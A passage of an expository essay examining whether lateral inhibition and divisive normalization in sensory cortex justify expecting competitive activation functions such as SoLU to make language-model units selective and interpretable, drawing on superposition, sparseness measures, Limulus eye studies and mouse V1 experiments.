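# Lateral inhibition and divisive normalization as biological precedents for activation functions that make neurons selective

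## Selective neurons, polysemantic units and the argument from biology

In lateral inhibition, active neurons suppress other neurons at the same stage of processing. Divisive normalization is a more specific rule in which a neuron's response equals its own input, usually raised to a power, divided by a constant plus the pooled input of a group of neurons. Neuroscientists use both ideas to describe sensory cortex, the parts of the brain's outer layer that handle sight, hearing and touch. Many neurons there are selective, meaning they respond strongly to a few stimuli and weakly or not at all to the rest. A typical neuron in the primary visual cortex responds to an edge at one angle and barely responds to a perpendicular one.

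Artificial neural networks also consist of many simple elements in layers, and in some of them a built-in rule makes the elements of a layer suppress one another. The best-known example in language models is the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022 in the hope of making its models easier to understand. The resemblance to cortex suggests that if competition goes with selectivity in the brain, it might also produce selectivity in an artificial network, and researchers might then be able to say what each element does. The strength of this argument depends on what "competition" and "selective" mean, and their meanings differ considerably between the two fields. Machine-learning papers also call the elements of an artificial layer "neurons", but "unit" is a safer name because it reserves "neuron" for the cell.

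### Inside an MLP layer

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of the word "bat", whose vector may at first carry features of both sports and animals, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. Attention layers make this change by carrying information from one token's vector to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers, sit between the attention layers and process each token's vector separately.

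An MLP layer multiplies its input vector $h$ by a matrix of learned weights and adds a learned constant vector, $u = W_1 h + b_1$. Each entry of $u$ is the drive of one unit. A nonlinear activation function turns the drives into the units' outputs, and a second matrix mixes those outputs into the layer's output vector. Without the activation function, the two matrices could be replaced by one.

With the common activation functions, a unit's output depends only on its own drive. ReLU keeps a positive drive unchanged and sets a negative one to zero. GeLU, which many transformers use, is a smooth variant of ReLU. With a competitive activation function, a unit's output also depends on the drives of other units. SoLU multiplies each drive by its softmax over all the drives in the layer, so a unit with a drive of 2 can have a substantial output on one token and almost none on the next, depending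 on the other units' drives.

The activation function also makes units worth examining individually. If a network applies only linear operations to a vector, one could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation afterwards without changing any output, so no set of axes is more meaningful than another. An activation function acts along particular axes, one per unit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such a set of axes a privileged basis in *Softmax Linear Units*, the paper that introduced SoLU. A privileged basis makes it plausible, but not certain, that single units correspond to meaningful properties of the input. They compare a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables, since a line of code makes little sense until one knows what its variables stand for.

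### Polysemantic units and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network or a brain area represents. Some units are monosemantic, meaning they respond to a single feature. Researchers have found units in vision models that detect curves, and units in language models that respond to text in one particular encoding. Many other units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several features with no evident connection. Elhage and colleagues describe a unit that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They concede that paws and cars might have something deep in common, but think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated features together.

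Language models seem to have many polysemantic units. Researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations of what each unit in the older model GPT-2 responds to. According to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of some 307,000 units, or under 2%. The other units are not necessarily all polysemantic, because an explanation can also fail when it is badly written or when the feature is hard to describe in a sentence.

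One possible reason networks have polysemantic units is that the directions representing features don't line up with individual units. Suppose a layer has two units and represents feature A by the activity (1, 1) and feature B by (1, −1). The two directions are at right angles, so a later layer can tell A from B perfectly, yet both units respond to both features.

The superposition hypothesis is the stronger claim that networks represent more features than they have units by giving the features overlapping directions. With two units again, three features A, B and C can have directions 120 degrees apart. A later layer can detect A by measuring how far the activity points along A's direction. If A alone is present, the reading is 1. If B alone is present, the reading is −1/2, which a ReLU turns into zero. When A and B occur together, each reads 1/2 instead of 1. This interference stays small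 on average as long as features are rare enough that two seldom occur together. With thousands of units, there is room for far more directions that barely overlap, so a network may be able to represent many more features with only a little interference.

These two explanations differ in whether redesigning the activation function could fix the problem. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) describes superposition as necessarily leading to polysemantic units. The converse, as in the title of the Alignment Forum post, does not hold, and the pair of features at right angles is a counterexample. A rule that favors concentrated activity could in principle give each feature in that pair its own unit, by pushing training towards (1, 0) and (0, 1). No activation function can give three features a unit each when there are only two units.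 Elhage and colleagues accept this, and expect the activation function to encourage features to align with units unless the gain from superposition is large enough to outweigh that effect.

### Sparse, selective, interpretable

People often conflate four properties when discussing competing units. Population sparseness is how few units in a population respond to a given input. Lifetime sparseness is how few inputs a given unit responds to. A unit is selective if it responds strongly to few inputs and weakly or not at all to others, and it is interpretable if a person can state the property it responds to.

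Putting a number on sparseness takes some care. In the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a unit counts as having fired whenever its output is positive. By that count a population with responses (4, 2, 1, 1) is not sparse at all, since all four units fired, even though one of them accounts for half the total. Neuroscientists often prefer a measure that carries the names of Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls, the square of the mean response divided by the mean of the squared responses:

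$$a = \frac{(\text{mean of } r)^2}{\text{mean of } r^2}$$

The responses (4, 2, 1, 1) have a mean of 2, which squares to 4, and the mean of their squares is 5.5, so $a = 4/5.5 \approx 0.73$. Lower values mean a sparser response. If all $N$ units respond equally, $a$ is 1; if only one responds, $a$ is $1/N$, or 0.25 for four units. When units are simply on or off, $a$ is the fraction that are on. The same formula measures lifetime sparseness if it is applied to one unit's responses to $N$ inputs instead of $N$ units' responses to one input. It assumes that responses are never negative, which suits firing rates better than it suits some artificial activations.

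Suppression alone need not make a population sparser, because multiplying every response by the same number leaves $a$ unchanged. If competition halves all four responses, to (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5), $a$ is still 0.73. Subtraction can lower $a$. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, subtracts from each unit 0.18 times the average activity of the other units in its layer, then applies a final ReLU. Applied to the original four responses, this rule takes 0.24 from the strongest unit, 0.36 from the next and 0.42 from each of the weak ones. The strongest unit loses least because it has no strong competitor. The responses become (3.76, 1.64, 0.58, 0.58), and $a$ falls to 0.61.

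A rule that reliably makes populations sparser need not make any single unit selective. Suppose a network has four units and four inputs, and one unit is driven so strongly that it silences the other three on every input. Population sparseness is then 0.25 on every input, the most extreme value possible. But the winner responds equally to everything, so its lifetime value is 1, the least selective possible, and the other three units never respond. Conversely, if all four units respond only to the same input, each has the lowest possible lifetime value, but that input activates the whole population. Competition produces selectivity only if different units win on different inputs, which depends on their drives and hence on the weights the network has learned.

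Lifetime sparseness measures a unit's selectivity, but its value depends on the chosen inputs as well as the unit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a unit, found in a test on antonyms in several languages, whose score perfectly separated the Arabic cases from the others. Its automatically written description mentions Arabic grammatical forms and prefixes. On a mixed corpus, a unit like that looks highly selective. On a page of formal Arabic, the same unit might respond to much of the text, and its lifetime sparseness would rise towards 1, indicating low selectivity, even though the unit had not changed.

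It also remains just as interpretable on that page, so it is plausibly a real case of a unit that is interpretable without being sparse. A clearer, hypothetical case is a unit whose output rises with the average brightness of a photograph. It responds to nearly every photograph, and anyone can say what it responds to. The cat, car and paw unit may be the opposite, sparse but not interpretable. In a large and varied collection of pictures, it may respond so rarely that its lifetime value is very low, yet nobody can name a property shared by the few pictures that activate it.

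### The argument and its users

With the terms separated, the argument from biology to artificial networks comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Neurons in sensory cortex compete: activity in some of them suppresses others.
2. This competition helps to make them selective.
3. Softmax-like activation functions, and winner-take-all functions, in which only the most strongly driven unit stays active, impose the same kind of competition on the units of an artificial layer.
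4. What competition does in cortex it will also do in a trained network.

Therefore networks with such activation functions will have selective, interpretable units.

The argument's premises don't establish that selective neurons are interpretable, and the jumble case shows that they need not be. The conclusion would follow only with the added premise that competing units become selective for properties people can name. Edges at an angle are such a property, which may be why the gap is easy to miss for anyone thinking of primary visual cortex. The premise fits other parts of the brain less well. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework* likens polysemantic units to biological neurons with mixed selectivity, whose responses depend on several variables at once. If the comparison is sound, the brain has something like polysemanticity even though its neurons compete.

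The presence of both competition and selective neurons in cortex does not show that competition helps make neurons selective. A neuron could prefer one edge angle entirely because of the pattern of its incoming connections, while inhibition only keeps overall activity in bounds. Whether competition in cortex is the same kind as in an activation function depends on which neurons suppress which, and by how much. In artificial networks, training adjusts every weight to reduce the network's errors, and may well produce weights that undo the activation function's intended effect.

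Almost nobody defends the whole argument in print. The SoLU paper takes very little from biology. Elhage and colleagues list architectural properties that might reduce polysemanticity, and note that one simple change, SoLU, achieves several of them, including lateral inhibition, approximate sparsity and superlinearity (output that grows more than proportionally with input). They use "lateral inhibition" as the name of a design property and cite no cortical recordings to support it. Instead, they argue from superposition that because SoLU preserves activity concentrated in one unit and shrinks activity spread over many, training with it should favor keeping features in single units. Human judges who did not know which model a unit came from could quickly find an explanation for about 60% of units in most of the SoLU models, compared with about 35% in ordinary models.

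The paper's survey of related work returns to the brain when it discusses sparse coding, a theory that the primary visual cortex represents an image as a sum of a few elements from a learned dictionary. Neuroscientists usually defend the theory by its biological plausibility or by the statistics of natural images. Elhage and colleagues suspect that much of its popularity comes from how readable the learned elements are, many of them small patches of stripes at one angle. This is a precedent of a sort for linking sparsity with interpretability, but it concerns an algorithm and is little evidence of what inhibition between neurons accomplishes. The paper's case for SoLU would be about as strong without any reference to the brain.

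Later writers have drawn the comparison more firmly. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the competition in SoLU as "analogous to lateral inhibition" and says it encourages certain units to specialize. Keller and Eisenmann write that SoLU encourages units to respond to one concept by inducing "competitive inhibition" within a layer. Both use the analogy to explain SoLU, not as evidence that it works. The review also describes a way in which SoLU fails, since the suppressed units remain polysemantic and a later rescaling step can amplify them again. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), a study of suppression in vision networks, doesn't mention the brain when it lists SoLU among the mechanisms by which one feature could inhibit another. It also lists top-k functions, which keep the $k$ largest values in a layer, and the softmax at the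 end of an image classifier, where one class inhibits another.

Some recent work does start from biology. Leon adds seven mechanisms modelled on the brain to a small network, including lateral inhibition, and explains the physiology behind several of the others. He describes the inhibition as suppressing "diffuse co-activation", which comes close to the claim that competition makes units selective. But his goal is to shorten grokking, the delay between a network's memorizing its training examples and its learning the rule behind them, not to make units interpretable, and lateral inhibition was not one of the two mechanisms that helped most. Cohen and Gilmore (2026) do aim for interpretability in *ConwayNet* and call their method "lateral inhibition", but they use the term broadly for any regulation of a unit by its neighbours, including excitation. Their rule comes from Conway's Game of Life,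 a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many neighbours are on, so evidence about cortex could hardly count for or against it.

*Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks* (2024) probably comes closest to making the full argument. It cites neuroscience for a mechanism by which a winning neuron amplifies its own activity and inhibits others, then builds a "lateral inhibition layer" out of a softmax, with the aim of making an image-recognition network that people can explain. The layer is meant to reduce redundancy, where many units respond equally to the same feature, whereas polysemanticity is one unit responding to many features. Removing duplicates would not by itself stop a unit from responding to cats, cars and paws. The paper proves that, within a group of competing units, the layer amplifies the winner's gradients during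 training, so the winner's weights change more than the others' do. That gives a reason to expect one unit to respond more strongly than the others to a given input, but the proof does not show which inputs a unit will win or whether they will have anything in common.

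## Lateral inhibition and which neurons inhibit which

Behind each coarse facet of a horseshoe crab's compound eye, a cluster of light-sensitive cells sends impulses towards the brain along its own nerve fibre. In the early 1930s, Haldan Keffer Hartline and C. H. Graham found that they could split the optic nerve until only one active fibre remained, which let them count the impulses from a single facet. Hartline at first thought these receptors were independent. Then he noticed that stray room light, which should have raised a receptor's firing rate, often lowered it. Facets with a more direct view of the lamps were inhibiting the one he was recording from.

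Hartline's Nobel lecture, *Visual receptors and retinal interaction* (1967), describes how light on a ring of 20 to 30 neighbouring facets slowed the discharge of a steadily lit receptor. The discharge slowed more when the light on the neighbours was brighter or covered more of them, and near neighbours generally had a larger effect than distant ones. Receptors inhibited each other through bundles of nerve fibres just behind the facets, and the inhibition vanished when the experimenters cut the bundles.

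Hartline and Ratliff (1958), in *Spatial Summation of Inhibitory Influences in the Eye of Limulus*, treated the eye as a set of simultaneous equations, one for each receptor:

$$r_p = e_p - \sum_{j \neq p} K_{p,j}\,(r_j - r^0_{p,j})$$

Here $e_p$ is the rate at which receptor $p$ fires when it alone receives light, and $r_p$ is its rate when other receptors receive light too. The inhibitory coefficient $K_{p,j}$ is the number of impulses receptor $p$ loses for each additional impulse that receptor $j$ fires. The threshold $r^0_{p,j}$ is the firing rate below which $j$ has no effect on $p$, so any term with $r_j$ below its threshold counts as zero. In general, the coefficients fall and the thresholds rise as the distance between the two receptors grows.

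The sum contains the neighbour's output $r_j$ rather than its excitation $e_j$, so a receptor that inhibits its neighbour also weakens the inhibition it gets back. Physiologists call this recurrent inhibition, and it is why the equations have to be solved together. In one pair that Hartline described, receptor A fired 53 impulses in 1.5 seconds when it alone received light and 43 when B was also lit. B fired 46 alone and 35 when both were lit. A lost 10 impulses while B fired 35, a ratio of about 0.29, and B lost 11 while A fired 43, a ratio of about 0.26. The coefficients must be at least that large, since firing below the threshold inhibits nothing.

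### Sharpening an edge

A simplified example shows how inhibition of this strength affects an image. Six units in a row receive inputs of 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 20, and the row continues with the same values at both ends. Each unit's output is its input minus 0.2 times the input of each immediate neighbour. A unit well inside the dim region outputs 10 − 0.2 × (10 + 10) = 6, but the last dim unit has a bright neighbour and outputs 10 − 0.2 × (10 + 20) = 4. The first bright unit has a dim neighbour and outputs 20 − 0.2 × (10 + 20) = 14, while those further in output 12. The six outputs are therefore 6, 6, 4, 14, 12 and 12.

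The edge now has a dip on its dim side and a peak on its bright side, and the ratio across it has grown from 2 to 3.5. All six units are still active. On the Treves-Rolls measure, where 1 means that every unit responds equally, the row's score falls only from 0.90 to 0.85. Using the neighbours' inputs is a shortcut, but it makes little difference to the shape. If the units inhibit one another through their outputs, as the crab's receptors do, the row settles at about 7.1, 7.5, 5.3, 16.2, 13.9, 14.4, with the same dip and peak.

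Ratliff and Hartline recorded such a profile in the real eye. They slowly moved a pattern with a gradual change from dim to bright across it and counted the impulses from one receptor. When a mask covered all the other receptors, the firing rate followed the light intensity. Without the mask, the rate had an extra minimum at the dim end of the gradient and an extra maximum at the bright end, where people see illusory dark and bright lines, called Mach bands, in the same pattern.

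Hartline cautioned that the nerve's activity remains a fairly faithful picture of the light and that "the effects are mild" beside those in more complex retinas. The crab's eye is a precedent for exaggerating differences between neighbours, but no receptor in it begins responding to a new feature, and the ordinary demonstrations do not show one receptor silencing the rest.

### When inhibition picks a winner

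The same kind of equation can pick a winner if the coefficients are larger. Suppose two units have drives of 10 and 8, each subtracts $w$ times the other's output from its own drive, and no output can go below zero:

$$r_1 = \max(0,\; 10 - w\,r_2), \qquad r_2 = \max(0,\; 8 - w\,r_1)$$

With $w = 0.5$, units with drives of 10 and 8 settle at outputs of 8 and 4, since 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8 and 8 − 0.5 × 8 = 4. The gap between them widens from 2 to 4. With $w = 0.9$, they settle at 10 and 0. The stronger unit's inhibition of 9 exceeds the weaker unit's drive of 8 and silences it. The silent unit inhibits nothing, so the stronger unit's output equals its full drive. The weaker unit falls silent once $w$ reaches 0.8, the ratio of the weaker drive to the stronger one.

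At $w = 1.5$ the outcome depends on which unit was active first. If unit 1 is already active at 10, it inhibits unit 2 by 15 and keeps it silent. But if unit 2 is already active at 8, it inhibits unit 1 by 12 and keeps it silent, even though unit 1 has the larger drive. Unit 2 can win this way whenever $w$ exceeds 10/8, or 1.25. Very strong competition therefore still produces one winner, but not always the unit with the larger drive.

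The cutoff at zero matters as much as the strength of the inhibition. Without the cutoff, the solution at $w = 0.9$ would be about 14.7 and −5.3, and the losing unit's negative output would excite the winner. Above $w = 1$, the two outputs would grow apart without limit.

Recurrence also matters. If each unit subtracts 0.9 times the other's drive in a single pass, the results are 2.8 and 0, so the weaker unit is silent but the stronger unit has lost most of its response. At $w = 1.5$ a single pass silences both. Reliably selecting one unit at near its full strength requires strong inhibition between outputs that cannot fall below zero. In the crab's eye, with coefficients near 0.3 and no inhibition from other neighbours, a receptor would need roughly three or four times its neighbour's excitation to silence that neighbour.

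### The circuit in cortex

The crab's receptors inhibit one another through branches of their own fibres. In the cortex, most excitatory cells are pyramidal cells, which excite the cells they contact. A pyramidal cell can therefore suppress another only by exciting an inhibitory interneuron, which then inhibits the target.

Biologists sort interneurons by the proteins they make. Parvalbumin cells mostly inhibit pyramidal cells on and around the cell body. Somatostatin cells act on the dendrites, the branches where much of a cell's input arrives. A third type makes vasoactive intestinal peptide, or VIP. *Identifying properties of pattern completion neurons in a computational model* (Baker and Gong, 2023) simulates one layer of mouse visual cortex with all three types. Of its 4,000 cells, 80% are excitatory and 20% inhibitory, which gives an idea of the proportions in real tissue. The excitatory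 cells contact one another and every type of interneuron. Parvalbumin cells contact excitatory cells and other parvalbumin cells, and somatostatin cells contact every type except their own.

To a first approximation, an interneuron's firing is a weighted sum of the firing of the pyramidal cells that contact it. The coefficient in the Hartline-Ratliff equation then has a cortical counterpart:

$$K_{p,j} = \sum_i b_{p,i}\,a_{i,j} \;-\; c_{p,j}$$

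The weight $a_{i,j}$ is the strength of the connection from pyramidal cell $j$ to interneuron $i$, $b_{p,i}$ is the strength from that interneuron to pyramidal cell $p$, and $c_{p,j}$ is any direct excitation from $j$ to $p$. Cell $j$ suppresses cell $p$ if the indirect route through interneurons is stronger than the direct route, and raises $p$'s activity if it is weaker. The formula leaves out longer routes, such as interneurons inhibiting one another, but it shows that the presence of inhibitory cells is not enough to determine whether two pyramidal cells compete.

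One long-standing view is that the sum is about the same for every pair. This would be so if each interneuron collected input from all the pyramidal cells around it and inhibited all of them in return, an arrangement called a "blanket of inhibition". The alternative is that the sum is larger for pyramidal cells with similar tuning (those that respond to similar stimuli). A small example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a vertical grating produces drives of 10 and 8 in two cells that prefer vertical, and 3 and 2 in two that prefer horizontal. Under a blanket, each cell loses 0.2 times the drive of each of the other three. Under tuned inhibition, each cell loses 0.6 times the drive of the one other cell with its preference, so the coefficients add up to 0.6 in both cases.

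| Preferred orientation | Drive | After blanket inhibition | After tuned inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 10 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| Vertical | 8 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Horizontal | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Horizontal | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Blanket inhibition removes the horizontal cells' weak responses to the wrong grating, making those cells more selective for orientation. Tuned inhibition leaves much of that activity in place but increases the ratio between the two vertical cells' responses from 1.25 to 2.6. Blanket inhibition is therefore the better choice if competition is meant to make cells respond to only one orientation, and tuned inhibition is better if it is meant to stop two cells from duplicating each other. Blanket inhibition is also simpler wiring for divisive normalization, because every cell can share one pooled signal.

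Anatomical evidence alone has not settled whether inhibition is blanket or tuned. Mackwood, Naumann and Sprekeler (2021), in *Learning excitatory-inhibitory neuronal assemblies in recurrent networks*, review the evidence from the primary visual cortex (V1). In mice, cells with different preferred orientations are intermixed, and pyramidal and parvalbumin cells connect whether or not they have similar tuning, which favours blanket inhibition. But the connections are stronger in both directions between cells that respond alike, with a correlation of 0.55 between response similarity and the strength of the inhibitory connection. In cats, neighbouring V1 cells tend to share a preferred orientation, so an interneuron that inhibits everything nearby would deliver tuned inhibition without selective wiring.

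### Stimulating one cell and watching the rest

A more direct test is to make one pyramidal cell fire and see what happens to the others. Chettih and Harvey (2019) did this in awake mice in *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*. They gave a sparse set of excitatory cells a light-sensitive protein, so that a laser aimed at one cell would make it fire, and recorded the activity of the surrounding cells with a fluorescent calcium sensor. Based on separate recordings in anaesthetized animals, they estimated that each stimulation added about six impulses within a quarter of a second. The mice saw faint moving gratings during the experiment, and the targeted cells were slightly less active than when they responded to their best stimulus, so the laser was not forcing them beyond their normal range.

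Laser light can spill onto cells other than the target, so Chettih and Harvey also aimed the laser at control sites with no light-sensitive cell and excluded pairs of cells less than 25 micrometres apart. For each of the remaining 153,689 pairs, which involved 518 targeted cells, they took the neighbour's response on stimulation trials, subtracted its average response to the same grating on control trials, and divided by the variability of that difference.

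On average, an excitatory cell suppressed its neighbours, but the effect varied with distance. Cells within about 70 micrometres tended to become more active, suppression peaked at around 110 micrometres, and the two effects balanced beyond 300. The six extra impulses lowered the population's activity by about 0.5% overall. Detecting this small effect required pooling many pairs. Chettih and Harvey had 150 to 200 repeats for each pair and estimate that they would have needed about 2,500 to measure a single pair with a signal as large as the noise. Their results are therefore averages, and are weak evidence about whether any particular cell inhibits another.

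They had measured every cell's tuning separately, so they could compare it with how much activity the cell lost. Cells with tuning similar to the target's lost more activity than cells with dissimilar tuning, at all the distances they examined. This held after they allowed for distance and for how closely the two cells' responses fluctuated together from trial to trial. Similarity in preferred orientation and flicker rate mattered, but similarity in preferred stripe width did not. The population's response to the target's preferred stimulus fell by around 2%.

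Blanket inhibition would not produce that pattern. Still, the measurement combines the effects of every route from the target to its neighbour, and it can't identify the interneurons responsible. Competition also doesn't seem to be the only effect, because nearby cells whose responses fluctuated together with the target's tended to gain activity, or at least to lose less.

### The somatostatin loop

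To identify the interneurons involved in lateral inhibition, Ogando, Abdeladim and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, stimulated groups of one to 100 pyramidal cells with the same preferred orientation while mice watched a grey screen, and recorded from labelled interneurons at the same time. Somatostatin cells became more active as the number of stimulated cells rose, and those that shared the group's preferred orientation responded most. Parvalbumin cells became less active, by an amount that did not depend on their tuning.

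To test the return half of the loop, they stimulated about ten somatostatin cells that preferred the same orientation and recorded from the pyramidal cells. Pyramidal cells that shared that preference lost more activity than those that preferred the perpendicular orientation. Together, the two halves show that similar pyramidal cells suppress one another through somatostatin cells. In the formula above, both $a$ and $b$ are largest for cells with similar preferences. This is better evidence for tuned inhibition than connection strengths are, because the experimenters drove each half of the loop directly.

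The pattern changed when the mice viewed gratings. Somatostatin cells still more strongly suppressed pyramidal cells that shared their orientation preference, but only when the grating was not at that orientation. Among pyramidal cells responding to their preferred orientation, the stimulated interneurons suppressed those that shared their preference slightly less. A classifier trained to read the grating's orientation from pyramidal cell activity had about 27% lower error when the stimulated somatostatin cells' preference was within 45 degrees of the grating's, though the statistical support for this improvement is modest (p = 0.04). A single fixed coefficient for each pair of cells, as in the crab's eye, does not capture inhibition that changes with the stimulus.

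### Excitation between similar cells

Pyramidal cells with similar tuning are also more likely than dissimilar cells to connect directly to one another, and their connections are stronger. The term $c$ in the formula represents these connections, which on their own would make similar cells excite one another. Neuroscientists had good reason to expect this excitation to dominate, because stimulating groups of similar cells in earlier experiments had evoked activity in the surrounding network that resembled the response to a real stimulus. In some cases the stimulation also altered the animal's behaviour. These results suggest that the network can fill in a partial pattern.

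Ogando and colleagues found both effects in the same mice, depending on how many cells they stimulated. They trained a classifier on responses to real gratings and applied it to the activity of pyramidal cells that the laser had not targeted. Stimulating one or two cells made the classifier less likely to predict the orientation those cells preferred, while stimulating 10 to 100 made it more likely.

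However, the average activity of nearby pyramidal cells fell in both conditions. With more than ten stimulated cells, activity fell most in cells preferring the perpendicular orientation, which made the matching orientation stand out. With small groups, the average activity of similar and perpendicular cells did not differ detectably, and the suppression of the matching orientation appeared only with the classifier, which weights some cells more than others. So on the simplest measure, average activity, the small groups did not reproduce what Chettih and Harvey had found for single cells.

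*The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex* is another study that stimulated groups of cells, and it found much less suppression of similar cells than Chettih and Harvey did. The paper gives several reasons for the difference. Most connections in cortex are weak, so ten cells firing together may have effects that one cell cannot. Chettih and Harvey also excluded a wider zone around each target, which may have hidden some nearby activation, and they stimulated cells while the mice were viewing gratings. Another factor, which doesn't apply to single-cell stimulation, is whether the stimulated cells are close together or spread out.

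Modellers have tried to show that one circuit could do all of this. *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks* (Sadeh and Clopath, 2020) uses network models to study how one cell's influence on others depends on their connections, and traces the apparent contradictions between experiments to patterns of connectivity. Mackwood and colleagues simulated 512 pyramidal cells, with direct excitation between similar ones, and 64 parvalbumin cells. At first the connections to and from the interneurons were random, and extra input to one pyramidal cell raised the activity of similar cells. These connections then adjusted to hold each pyramidal cell near a target firing rate. Afterwards, the same extra input suppressed similar cells more than dissimilar ones, although the direct excitation remained. The reversal did not happen when Mackwood and colleagues froze the connections on either side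 of the interneurons.

So tuned inhibition can outweigh tuned excitation, and a model with only untuned inhibition did not produce the suppression. One difficulty is that Mackwood and colleagues interpret their interneurons as parvalbumin cells, but Ogando and colleagues found that parvalbumin cells were the ones that became less active after stimulation. Mackwood and colleagues note that their result is not specific to that cell type. They also predict that in young mice, whose inhibition is not yet tuned, stimulating one cell should raise the activity of similar cells, which experiments could test.

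In Baker and Gong's simulation, excitatory cells could both suppress and activate one another. Stimulating a single excitatory cell suppressed the others on average, and suppressed cells with similar preferences most. Somatostatin cells fired more with each additional stimulated cell, while parvalbumin cells did not respond until at least four were active. Yet when Baker and Gong strengthened the connections within a group of about 40 excitatory cells, stimulating just two of them set off most of the group in slightly under 5% of trials, about the same rate that experimenters had reported in living mice. Whether a pair set off the group depended heavily on how close the other cells in it were to firing, which may be part of why experiments disagree.

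To explain the switch from suppression to enhancement, Ogando and colleagues built a model in which inhibition grows quickly with the first few active cells and excitation catches up later. In the model, similar cells lost activity when one or two cells were active and gained it when 25 were. The connection strengths were tuned to reproduce the group's own experiment, so the model shows that the explanation is coherent but gives little independent evidence for it.

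*Efficient coding in biophysically realistic excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks* (Koren, Blanco Malerba and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why a brain would have tuned inhibition. It derives a network from the requirement that it represent a stimulus accurately while firing as little as possible. Each cell fires only if its impulse would reduce a combined measure of error and activity. In the resulting network, connections link excitatory and inhibitory cells with similar tuning, and networks with unstructured connections were less efficient. Competition between similar cells is therefore useful in this model. However, the model has no direct connections between excitatory cells, so it does not explain how the competition persists when those connections are present.

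### How well the first premise holds

The argument from biology starts from the premise that neurons in sensory cortex suppress one another, which is true in the upper layers of mouse V1. When experimenters made between one and 100 pyramidal cells fire, the average activity of other pyramidal cells dropped, with or without a grating on the screen. This is much stronger evidence of competition than the presence of inhibitory cells or the resemblance between a crab's eye and a human illusion.

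Most of this evidence comes from one area of one species, though, so it is uncertain whether it extends to sensory cortex in general. It also supports a weaker form of competition than the word may suggest. In the two-unit example, the weaker unit fell silent only when each unit subtracted at least 0.8 times its own output from the other, whereas six extra impulses from a mouse cell reduced its population's activity by half a percent. The two numbers are not on the same scale, and many active cells together could suppress far more activity than one. But the photostimulation results don't require recurrent inhibition strong enough to leave only one cell active, and the milder kind that sharpens an edge would also fit them.

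The evidence that active cells suppress others is stronger than the evidence about which ones they suppress. The single-cell results and the somatostatin loop point to competition among similar cells, which would reduce duplication. Large groups of active cells, however, suppressed dissimilar cells more, which is closer to what selectivity would need, and a real image presumably activates large groups. SoLU's softmax runs over every unit in a layer, whether or not the units respond to similar things. This resembles blanket inhibition, the form of lateral inhibition with the least support in mouse V1.

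## Divisive normalization

Receptors in the horseshoe crab's eye subtract from one another's firing rates, but neuroscientists more often describe suppression in the mammalian visual cortex as division. In the usual account of V1, also called the striate cortex, each cell sums the light on its patch of the image, using positive and negative weights, and its firing rate cannot go below zero. This account left many measurements unexplained, so *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex* (Heeger, 1992) added a stage in which the cells inhibit one another. This inhibition makes their responses relative to the contrast of the stimulus (how far its light and dark parts differ).

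In the form that later became standard, the response of neuron $i$ is

$$r_i = \gamma\,\frac{D_i^{\,n}}{\sigma^n + \sum_j D_j^{\,n}}$$

The drive $D_i$ is the neuron's own weighted sum of its inputs, with negative values set to zero. The model raises every drive to the power $n$ before summing and dividing. In V1, fitted values of $n$ run from about 1 to 3.5 and average about 2. The sum in the denominator covers the normalization pool, which includes neuron $i$ itself and many neurons with other preferences. The constant $\gamma$ sets the overall scale of the responses.

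The constant $\sigma$ prevents division by zero and determines how large the pooled drive must be before neurons noticeably affect one another. If the pooled drive is much smaller than $\sigma^n$, the denominator barely changes from one stimulus to the next, and each neuron responds almost as if it were alone. If the pooled drive is much larger, $\sigma$ hardly matters and the response depends on the neuron's share of the total. The softmax function has a similar form, with an exponential in place of the power.

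### What the model explains

V1 neurons' responses level off at high contrast, whereas a neuron that only added up its inputs would double its response whenever the contrast doubled. A maximum firing rate alone would not explain this. When a grating's orientation drives a neuron weakly, its response levels off at about the same contrast, even though it is firing far below the rate it can reach for a better-oriented grating.

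Normalization explains this because contrast affects both the numerator and the denominator. When a single grating of contrast $c$ is on the screen, every drive is proportional to $c$, and with suitable scaling the equation becomes

$$r = \gamma_\theta\,\frac{c^n}{\sigma^n + c^n}$$

where $\gamma_\theta$ is the neuron's sensitivity to a grating at angle $\theta$. Suppose $n$ is 2, $\sigma$ is 20% contrast, and $\gamma_\theta$ is 50 impulses per second at the neuron's preferred angle and 10 at a poor one.

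| Contrast | Response at preferred angle | Response at poor angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2 |
| 20% | 25 | 5 |
| 40% | 40 | 8 |
| 80% | 47 | 9.4 |

Both columns reach half their maximum at 20% contrast, and the neuron responds five times as strongly to the preferred angle as to the poor one at every contrast. The neuron's tuning curve, a plot of its response against angle, therefore grows taller with contrast but keeps its shape, as physiologists find in real neurons.

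The division also makes the response a more reliable indicator of the angle. If the denominator were fixed at $\sigma^2$, this neuron would respond at 50 to its preferred grating at 20% contrast and at 160 to the poor one at 80%, so a strong response could mean either a good angle or high contrast. With normalization, the same two gratings produce 25 and 9.4. This makes it modestly easier to say what a neuron responds to, since the answer depends less on the strength of the stimulus.

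Normalization also explains cross-orientation suppression. Physiologists find that a grating perpendicular to a V1 neuron's preferred angle may produce no response by itself, yet reduce the response to a preferred grating when the two overlap. In the model, the perpendicular grating, or mask, adds nothing to the numerator but drives other neurons in the pool:

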